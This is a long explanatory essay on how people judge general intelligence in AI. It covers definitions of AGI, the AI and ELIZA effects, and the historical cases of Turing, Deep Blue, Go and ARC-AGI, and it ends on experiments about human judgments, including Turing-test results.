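# Human-likeness and shifting standards in judgments of general intelligence in AI

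## What "general", "human-level" and "human-like" mean

Since the 1950s, people have judged machine intelligence mostly by comparing it with human intelligence, and the comparison has changed as machines have improved. Some of the changes look like prejudice against machines, while others replaced tests that turned out to measure very little. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, November 2025), the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recalls asking a friend when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence. The friend replied that it already had, because most people in 1995 would have called the AI of 2025 humanlike, maybe superhuman, if they had seen it. On this view, the standard changes each time AI gets better.

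Nobody can run that experiment, so the friend's claim is a conjecture. It is plausible as a guess about first impressions, but someone in 1995 who used the system for a month might have found faults that a first conversation hides, and might then have asked for more. That stricter demand would come from experience and would not be a retreat. Béchard half agrees with the friend but still thinks something is missing. Part of the trouble is that "humanlike" can mean several different things in an exchange like this one.

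### Four terms that come apart

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including new ones. This is close to an informal definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025): "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition mentions humans. Psychologists, however, use the term for a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" mostly without referring to this older meaning, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes.

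Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, and definitions of it usually include a comparison with humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve wherever an operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. Legg independently coined the term in 2001, for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin describe AGI without comparing it to humans, as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. OpenAI's charter compares AGI with humans in economic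 terms, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Human-level" means performing as well as a stated group of humans on stated tasks, by whatever method. "Human-like" means resembling humans in behaviour, pattern of strengths, inner workings or way of learning. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but they are logically independent, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) points out. A system may reach human level by methods unlike ours, and a system modelled on humans may perform far below us.

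Three familiar machines show how these terms differ. A pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it can do nothing else and doesn't resemble a person in any interesting way. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in the journal Nature, argues that today's language models are generally intelligent, but it too uses the calculator as a clear example of something that is not. A chess program such as IBM's Deep Blue is above human level at a game that people long took as a proxy for thinking. It is just as narrow as the calculator, and unlike a human player, it chooses its moves by searching through far more positions than any person could. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes like a person and can discuss almost any topic. Its level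 varies a good deal from task to task, and people disagree about whether it is general.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, classifies systems by how well and how broadly they perform, not by how closely they resemble humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the resulting table. Calculator software is "narrow non-AI". Deep Blue is "virtuoso narrow AI", which performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. ChatGPT, as it stood in 2023 and 2024, is "emerging AGI", which matches or slightly exceeds an unskilled person on a broad range of non-physical tasks. The two axes still apply, although the placements are dated.

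Definitions of AGI can give opposite verdicts on the same system because they measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against six families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological profile or the efficiency of learning did not. The economic family could not settle it without data on how much human labour the systems replace, and under the sixth, the question has no yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight.

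### Five ways human-likeness enters a judgment

In the most direct sense, a machine is human-like if a judge cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. The Turing test checks this by having a judge exchange typed messages with a human and a machine and then say which is which. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that in a test in March 2025 judges took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Passing shows that a machine can converse like a human for as long as the test lasts. The test is an awkward measure of anything beyond that, since a machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would have to hide this to pass.

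Another way to define general intelligence is by the human pattern of strengths. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It takes its list of abilities from a psychological theory of how human abilities divide up, and reports that current models were strong in knowledge-heavy areas and very weak at storing long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues use ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report a capability profile, which gives a system's score on each ability separately. Both lists come from studies of people. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for artificial systems, and that such systems probably have processes that humans lack. A gap in the profile is therefore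 a reason to look for tasks that the system will fail, and those tasks are the real evidence. Béchard adds that AI looks uneven partly because we measure it against ourselves. Humans are uneven too, since we reason flexibly but our skulls limit how much we can store.

The human baseline is the human score with which a machine's score is compared, and it depends on several choices. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Other researchers compare with a well-educated adult, or with skilled adults only. If the median adult in the broad sample scores 60% on a test and the median professional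 scores 85%, a system that scores 75% is human-level or below it depending on which baseline is chosen. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a definition, because people vary so widely and because their own competence fits a narrow range of tasks. That seems too strong for practical purposes. Comparing a system with a stated baseline on stated tasks is a good measurement, and it becomes a problem only when someone calls the system "human-level" without stating the baseline and the tasks.

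Some people look beyond results and consider whether a system's inner workings are human-like. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's standard for "true intelligence" consists of architectural features drawn from human cognition, such as the fusion of several senses. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a more general reason for looking inside, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A large enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. How a machine produced its answers is therefore proper evidence, and Maudlin denies that using it is a bias. The example shows that behaviour alone cannot settle every conceivable case, but not that the workings must be human. A program with a general method of addition differs from a table of memorised sums, even if its method is not the one children learn at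 school.

The last category is human circumstances: having a body, having goals of one's own, and learning from few examples. Some of these are more relevant to general intelligence than others. Chen and colleagues argue that a body is not required, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, replied that Chen and colleagues define AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and that some of those tasks involve movement. Some definitions include independent goals, as in Goertzel and Pennachin's "autonomous self-control" and OpenAI's "highly autonomous". Learning from few examples is central for the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. A critic who shares Chollet's definition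 can count slow learning against a machine without being parochial, though someone who cares only about the finished skill may reasonably ignore it.

### Opposite errors

Two well-known effects influence judgments of machine intelligence in opposite directions. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute force, and chess soon mattered less in discussions of intelligence. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to see understanding in a program because it talks like a person. It is named after a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, but that some users believed understood them.

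The AI effect is sometimes justified. José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who called AI the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. A machine may be able to do such a task by a shortcut that no person could take, and Hernández-Orallo describes the AI effect as what happens to tasks that machines have solved "without full-fledged intelligence". People who stop counting such a task as evidence of intelligence have learned that it doesn't always require intelligence.

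Anthropomorphism and anthropocentric bias are broader errors that can occur without any change over time. Anthropomorphism means crediting a machine with human qualities without sufficient evidence, as when a reader takes a chatbot's sentence "I am lonely" as proof of loneliness. Anthropocentric bias means holding a machine to human standards, or denying it an ability because it works differently, without good reason. For example, someone might deny that a program can add because it doesn't use the human method. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, suspect that researchers fall into anthropocentric bias out of a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare the two errors and connect anthropocentric bias, which they treat as the neglected one,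 with "anthropodenial", primatologist Frans de Waal's word for a similar blindness towards animals.

Both errors involve confusing competence with performance. Competence is what a system can do under good conditions, and performance is what it does on a given test. A student may do well by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject but do badly because of panic. Panic is here an auxiliary factor, which is something other than the ability being measured that lowers the score. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of the mirror test, which an animal passes by noticing a mark on its body in a mirror and trying to remove it. An animal may fail because the mark does not bother it.

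Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. They ask whether a model could score well without competence, but rarely whether a competent model could score badly. The complaint is fair, but an ingenious defender can blame any failure on some auxiliary factor. Researchers can test such an explanation by naming the factor, removing it and seeing whether the score goes up. For example, if a student fails a problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper, the first failure came from having to work without them, not from a lack of competence.

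### Telling a biased change of standard from a justified one

Defining these terms is not enough to determine whether, in a given case, people moved the standard out of prejudice or for a good reason. Three questions help with that, though they were devised for this report and are not established in the literature, and their answers will not always agree.

1. Did people state the new criterion before a machine passed the old test?
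2. Would ordinary humans meet it?
3. Does it predict anything that the old test did not?

Timing matters because if a criterion appears only after a machine has succeeded, people may have introduced it to exclude the machine. One complaint about chatbots is that they cannot learn lasting new skills after training. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for this kind of learning in 2007, long before ChatGPT, so the criterion was not added after the fact. But someone has proposed nearly every criterion in advance, so an early date means more if the people who now insist on the criterion also held it earlier. A late criterion can still be a good one if the old test failed in a way that nobody had foreseen.

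Asking whether ordinary humans could meet a standard shows when it has risen too high. Béchard remarks, with some irony, that under the idea of AGI, game-playing programs also had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. Very few people could do even one of these things. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this fault "anthropofabulation", which Millière and Rathkopf explain as a human-centred definition of an ability combined with an exaggerated picture of how well humans do. A hospital or an airline may still have good reason to demand more of a machine than of a person. But failing such a product standard does not show that the machine lacks general intelligence, because we grant general intelligence to people who would fail it too.

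Prediction probably matters most of the three. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from a 1976 critique by the computer scientist Drew McDermott and applies it to researchers' habit of naming tests after the skill they hope to measure. A high score on a test with "reading" in its name leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". A critic who follows up with new texts and differently worded questions has changed the test, but the change is worthwhile if the new scores better predict how the system will handle unfamiliar documents. They might, according to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, because an ordinary benchmark score mixes a system's capacity with its exposure to similar material in training, and new material helps to separate the two.

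The answers can differ for a single requirement, such as having a body. This requirement is long-standing. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols get their meaning only through some connection to things outside language, such as perception and action. Every ordinary human also meets it. Whether the requirement is justified therefore depends on whether having a body predicts success at tasks that a text-only system would fail, which experiments can investigate.

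The same questions apply when people lower a standard so that a machine passes. Adnan Darwiche's *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) discusses this in a section called "Moving the Goalposts". Darwiche writes that early machine translation researchers measured success by how far a system fell short of 100% accuracy. A main use was intelligence work, where a mistranslation could set off a political crisis. By 2017 the main use was translating web pages, and people in the field spoke of "gist translation". They adopted the looser standard after the stricter one had proved too hard to meet, and meeting it is weaker evidence that a translation is safe to rely on. The looser standard is good enough for readers who want the gist of a foreign web page, as long as nobody reports meeting it as success on the original task.

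## The historical record: what people said before and after each test was passed

The AI effect is partly a historical claim, and the best evidence for it would be two dated statements by the same person, one from before a machine succeeded at a task and one from after it. Such pairs are rare. More often, one person set the test and another rejected the result, or a critic had asked for something different from the start.

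### Turing gives up chess for conversation

Alan Turing described the psychology behind the AI effect in 1948, before any computer could play chess. In a report called "Intelligent Machinery", he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He added that we "have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something if we are "able to explain and predict its behaviour". So one person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) connects this passage with Turing's later choice of ordinary people as judges, since experts on machines would tend to explain the intelligence away. Scholars still disagree about whether Turing thought it was a mistake to stop seeing a machine as intelligent once we understand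 how it works.

Turing's own test in 1948 used chess. A judge played against a person and against a "paper machine", a second person who followed written rules as a computer would, and Turing reported that the judge might find it hard to tell them apart. He thought learning languages would be more impressive, "since it is the most human of these activities", but that it probably required sense organs and the ability to move around.

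By 1950 Turing had replaced chess with conversation as his test of machine intelligence. Bernardo Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, traces the change to arguments with two colleagues at Manchester in 1949. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that June that he would not accept that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that a machine could play routine chess automatically because people can specify the rules. Gonçalves concludes that Turing dropped chess because it did not impress philosophers, and chose language because his opponents had asked for it.

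The evidence about Jefferson is good. Turing marked up his copy of Jefferson's lecture in pencil, and in his 1950 paper he imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written. The evidence about Polanyi is weaker, because the remark about chess comes from a book he published in 1958, not from the minutes of their 1949 seminar.

None of this fits the AI effect very well. Jefferson and Polanyi could not have been reacting to a machine's success at chess, because there had been none. The demand for language was also far older than computers. Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that no machine could talk as people do, and Turing had marked Jefferson's summary of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Descartes's further argument about generality, which was that a machine needs a special arrangement for each kind of action,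 whereas reason "can be used in all kinds of situations". Turing, who changed the test, was the machines' best-known advocate, and he wanted a test that his opponents would find hard to refuse.

Turing begins *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by arguing against settling whether machines can think by looking at how people use the words, since that would turn the question into "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". But he also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected educated opinion to move towards accepting that machines think, the reverse of the AI effect. He was wrong about the date, as the arguments over chess in the 1990s show.

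In a 1951 talk quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but that few people would accept this as "an adequate proof". He said the machine would keep repeating its errors, and nobody could argue it out of them. He thought a machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive, but that building the desired answers into its education would be cheating. Someone who discounts a scripted chatbot is therefore applying a condition that Turing himself added.

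The organisers of later contests mostly ignored that condition, which lowered the standard for machines. PC Therapist, a program that worked in the style of ELIZA, won the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot competition, in each of its first three years. After a similar contest in London drew headlines in 2014, Hernández-Orallo complained in *AI Evaluation* that the results were not significantly different from earlier ones, or even from ELIZA's fifty years before.

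### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, but it took four decades. Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Garry Kasparov in February 1996, lost that match, and won the rematch in May 1997.

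A New York Times report from February 1996, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes Simon as saying "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", although he admitted that he had not expected brute force to contribute so much. He did, however, come to rate chess lower. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives separate views of the rematch. In theirs, Simon and Toshinori Munakata sort the tasks that machines handle into simple, moderately difficult and very difficult, and place chess against grandmasters near the top of the moderately difficult group.

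Simon and Munakata also doubted that brute force explained the result. IBM had doubled Deep Blue's speed between the matches. After discarding poor lines, the program had perhaps four or five continuations to consider at each turn, so looking one turn further ahead took four or five times as much computation. Doubling the speed therefore let it look only a little under half a turn further ahead (log 2 / log 4.5). Yet grandmasters saw a qualitative change in its play, especially in its ability to adapt to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge, such as a large store of openings and better rules for valuing positions. They were partly guessing, since IBM said little in public about the program's knowledge. If they were right, people who dismissed the win as mere calculation misunderstood how the machine won.

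Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", not just chess programs, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996 he told the New York Times: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. In the book he had ranked chess with musical composition and literature as a creative activity, but he now ranked it below them because he believed music and writing required a soul.

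I don't think this is a simple case of prejudice, because the 1979 passage was a prediction that failed. Once a program that could only play chess was winning games against the world champion, Hofstadter had to either call it generally intelligent or give up the link between chess and general intelligence. The first option was not credible, since Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, as Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match. Hofstadter also admitted the change openly, before the machine had won a match.

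The new criterion is less impressive than the reasons for dropping the old one, because few people can compose music at the level Hofstadter had in mind and nobody knows how to check for a soul. He later gave a different reason for being unmoved. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how people play chess, and he traced his distaste for such projects to the start of his career. That may well be true, but it does not change what he predicted in print.

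Kasparov changed his mind too. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (Time, March 1996), he recalled Deep Blue offering him a pawn, "a wonderful and extremely human move", and called it his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. In 2010 he wrote that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. Losing the rematch may have soured him. But he had credited the machine with intelligence because one move looked human, so his 1996 judgment may have been an ELIZA effect that he later corrected.

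The philosopher John Searle did not need a new standard to dismiss computer chess. In 1996 he called chess "a trivial game" from a mathematical point of view, because nothing in it is hidden from the players. He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had argued since 1980 that a program could give all the right answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Simon and Searle never agreed, so putting the 1958 sentence about the core of human intellect next to Searle's remark gives the false impression that "people" retreated. The weakness of Searle's standard is instead that no performance by a machine could meet it.

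John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, was disappointed by Deep Blue for scientific reasons. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he recalled a 1965 remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics would have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies. Early programs had picked out promising moves and ignored the rest, as people do. Around 1969, programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the early programs sometimes discarded good ones. McCarthy believed this had replaced thought with computing power, although he later learned that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search. He suggested tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines.

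*Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) proposed new forms of competition that would benefit AI research more. McCarthy was complaining about computer chess before a computer had beaten the world champion, so his complaint was not an excuse for that defeat, although such an excuse would sound similar.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), Drew McDermott accepted the common objection that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as more than "a 'little bit' intelligent", if it was intelligent at all. But he thought another common objection, that it searched blindly, was fallacious. A grandmaster's skill might come largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, and we would call this insight because the right position just occurs to the player. A computer that did the same would have to check the positions one by one in plain view, and it would look as blind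 as Deep Blue. McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence will build it out of steps that are not themselves intelligent, so seeing such steps in a machine doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence. He used Hofstadter's comparison with flight for the opposite purpose, saying that to deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

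I find McDermott's argument convincing, and we can use it to judge the later cases. It can be reasonable to object that a machine is narrow, but someone who objects by merely describing its method also needs to explain why that method matters.

### Go, common sense, exams and mathematics

People immediately began looking for a test to replace chess. In February 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited. "Chess Isn't Tough Enough" appeared in *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), AAAI's collection of papers from a workshop on the match. A 1997 New York Times article compared chess to a medieval battle and Go to a world war with several skirmishes going on at once.

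McCarthy argued that a Go program would have to discard most moves without examining them, because a Go player has up to 361 possible moves and a chess player only about 40. It would also have to divide the board into regions, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact, as people do. He called this partitioning "absolutely necessary for Go".

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It picked out promising moves using a neural network trained on human games and on games against itself, but it had no separate step for dividing up the board. McCarthy was therefore apparently wrong that Go required such a step, unless the network had learned something equivalent. He died in 2011, so we don't know whether he would have said AlphaGo met his standard. The objection that Deep Blue was too narrow also applied to AlphaGo,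 which played only Go.

Language models were a much harder case for critics because they are not narrow in this way. Any current chatbot can answer Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate, which were a small test of common sense. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a more formal test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which each question requires working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? The answer changes if "big" becomes "small", so Levesque expected that a program would need everyday knowledge to do well. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of such questions right, and people began to doubt that the questions had required common sense.

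*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay about when it is fair to change a test, describes a similar change. It says that "we" used to think common-sense facts captured something essential about understanding, until language models mastered CommonsenseQA, a test of such facts. This admission is hard to use as evidence because no particular person is on record as having held the earlier view.

Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before language models, that learning and using language requires no intelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who now calls fluent conversation a trick. But Searle came close to claiming it in 1980, and in 1949 Jefferson had demanded that a machine have feelings as well as write a sonnet. Critics who now say that a chatbot's poem expresses nothing are repeating Jefferson's objection, though any who said that no machine would ever write a passable poem were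 wrong.

Professional exams are a weaker example of a test that people abandoned. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The bar exam was designed to license lawyers, not to detect general intelligence in machines. It works tolerably well because people who can pass it usually have other abilities that it does not check, but this may not be true of a machine. The worry about rote learning is also old, and it applies to people too. Turing wrote in 1950 that examiners use oral questioning to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A critic who wants follow-up questions after a written exam is asking for the same thing as Turing, but should then accept the result if the machine answers them well.

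The demand that machines produce original mathematics also dates from the Manchester arguments. At the 1949 seminar, Polanyi used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that minds can solve problems machines cannot. The mathematician Max Newman replied that logic could not settle the matter. He said people's real doubt was whether a machine could do anything radically new, and that the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

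In 1996 a computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved a new theorem, and a year later McDermott mentioned it as one of many small improvements. By 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so machine proof can no longer be treated as a minor curiosity. Some critics may now ask for new concepts instead of answers to questions humans have posed. Newman's example had already suggested this demand, but it is a test of genius that nearly every human would fail.

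### ARC-AGI, where the test-makers announce each new criterion

*Summits and Goalposts* gives the history of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests begun by François Chollet in 2019. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. AI systems scored around 5% at first, while people got nearly everything right. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o3 reached about 80%, above the human baseline. A second version followed in early 2025, with more weight on interpreting symbols and combining rules, and models took about a year to approach human level. The third version, released in March 2026, is interactive and tests exploration, goal-setting and planning. Models that spring scored under 1%.

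The essay defends these changes with a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When observations contradict a theory, its supporters can revise it in a way that predicts something new, or in a way that only explains the failure away. For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers worked out where an unseen planet would have to be and found Neptune there. Supporters of the Earth-centred model of the universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to it without predicting anything new. The essay compares ARC-AGI to the search for Neptune because each version sets out in advance what a machine will have to do.

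That is a real difference from objections invented after the fact, but it doesn't settle whether the standard shifted. The second version came out after o3 had done well on the first, so the criterion was new for o3. A rule that Chollet stated in December 2024 connects the versions: AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This rule defends the series against the charge that its criteria are improvised, and ordinary people meet the standard by definition.

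However, the rule counts only the tasks on which people beat machines, so a system that surpassed us at almost everything could fail because of a few odd puzzles. The designers also look for tasks that current models cannot do, which partly explains the low scores at launch. The comparison with Neptune holds only if scores on a new version predict how well systems do at something other than ARC puzzles. *Summits and Goalposts* offers no evidence on this.

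### Who changed, and who had said so all along

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The same person changed position | Turing, from chess to conversation (1948 to 1950); Hofstadter, on whether chess needs thought (1979 to 1996); Kasparov, on Deep Blue (1996 to 2010) |
| Different people spoke before and after, or nobody clearly set the test | Newell, Shaw and Simon against Searle on chess; Go; common-sense questions; the bar exam |
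| The criterion was there beforehand | Jefferson on feeling (1949); Newman on originality (1949); Turing on learning (1951); Searle on understanding (1980); McCarthy on computer chess (1989); Chollet's rule (2024) |

Simon does not fit neatly into any of these groups because he continued to call machine chess a kind of thinking while rating chess less highly. ARC-AGI belongs in the last group only if judged by Chollet's general rule rather than by its separate versions. Even the top row gives the AI effect little support. Turing changed his test before any machine had passed it, and Hofstadter was responding to a failed prediction. Kasparov comes closest to showing the AI effect, but his first judgment may have been too generous.

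### Passing a test can show that it was a bad test

MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007) asks whether Deep Blue's victory showed that machines could think or that chess was not as deep as people had thought. Many critics chose the second answer, and the case for it is strong. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compares chess with arithmetic. People cannot do arithmetic without using their minds, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind.

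Suppose that half of all generally intelligent systems could learn to play champion-level chess, but only one in a thousand narrow programs could. A win would then favour general intelligence by 500 to 1. Now suppose we discover that, with enough engineering, half of all narrow programs could do it too. The ratio drops to 1 to 1, and a win is no longer evidence that the winner is generally intelligent. People who stop using chess as a test after learning this are responding to evidence, and it would be odd to call that moving the goalposts.

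But the argument needs independent evidence that the winner lacks general intelligence. Such evidence was easy to find for Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is much harder to find for a system that also writes essays, passes exams and proves theorems. A critic who declares each of these tests worthless only because a machine has passed it is reasoning in a circle, since this assumes that the machine is not intelligent. The critic has to find something instead that the system fails at and that a generally intelligent system should be able to do. Pointing out that we know how the system works is not enough, for the reason McDermott gave.

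A long run of discarded tests should also worry the critics. They may be bad at picking tests. Or intelligence may consist largely of abilities like the ones tested, and the critics may be waiting for something more that does not exist.

### Famous sayings and a missing count

The AI effect is known largely through a few sayings, some better documented than others. "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" appears in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter credits it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." McCarthy is often quoted as complaining that no one calls it AI any more once it works, but the quotation became popular through tributes after his death and should be treated only as attributed to him. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* describes a chorus of critics who greeted each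 success by saying that it was not thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that once researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people call it mere computation.

Of these sayings, Tesler's own version and McCorduck's are about what counts as intelligence or thinking, while the version in Hofstadter's book and the one credited to McCarthy are about what counts as AI, which is partly a matter of branding. People may stop calling speech recognition "AI" because it has become an ordinary feature of their phones, without changing their minds about intelligence.

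None of the four sayings comes with numbers. Nobody seems to have sampled people who named a test in advance and checked what each said after a machine passed it. Without that, we cannot tell how common the AI effect is, because a critic who reverses himself makes a better story than one who keeps to his standard or concedes. On Deep Blue, Hofstadter and Kasparov changed their verdicts, while Simon, Searle and McCarthy largely kept theirs. But these are five famous men whose views editors chose to print, so we can infer little from them about how everyone else reacted.

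## Experiments on how people judge machines

In an experiment, a researcher can put the same questions to hundreds of ordinary participants and vary one thing between groups, rather than rely on the recorded views of a few famous people. But researchers have rarely asked directly what counts as intelligence, so the exact question they asked matters as much as the result.

### What people call essential to being human

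In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published a set of experiments on what they called "the AI effect", using the term differently from earlier writers. They became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the world's top Go players. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), an article for Stanford's business school, they noticed that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

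Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes and classed ten as shared with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. They classed the other ten as distinctive of humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. To check the split, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, slightly on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones. The split is therefore based on what the public believed about AI at the time rather than on tests of machines.

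About 800 other people then read one of two articles, "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or a piece on the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. The result held in further experiments, including one where the researchers only told participants that AI was improving. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin count four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, in addition to the survey.

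They had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes lower, but people who had just read about AI's progress considered logic and language as essential to being human as the others did. This weakens the case for citing these experiments as proof that people move the goalposts, because the nearest equivalent of the older AI effect would have been a lower rating for logic.

Even a lower rating would have been only indirect evidence about judgments of intelligence, because the question was about being human. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and also that a machine without love is highly intelligent. Several of the distinctive attributes, such as being spiritual or having relationships, are not abilities. The experiments also predate the public's familiarity with ChatGPT, and people who have since joked with a chatbot might no longer consider humour distinctively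 human.

### Turing tests with and without a persona

Judges in a Turing test answer a question about a particular conversation, which makes the test more concrete. The 73% result for GPT-4.5 comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which 284 people played 1,023 games. Judges questioned a human and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was the human. The participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific.

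In some games, the researchers gave the language model a persona, instructing it to play a specific human character with a particular writing style. The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human. A judge guessing at random would pick the program half the time.

| Program | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
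| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

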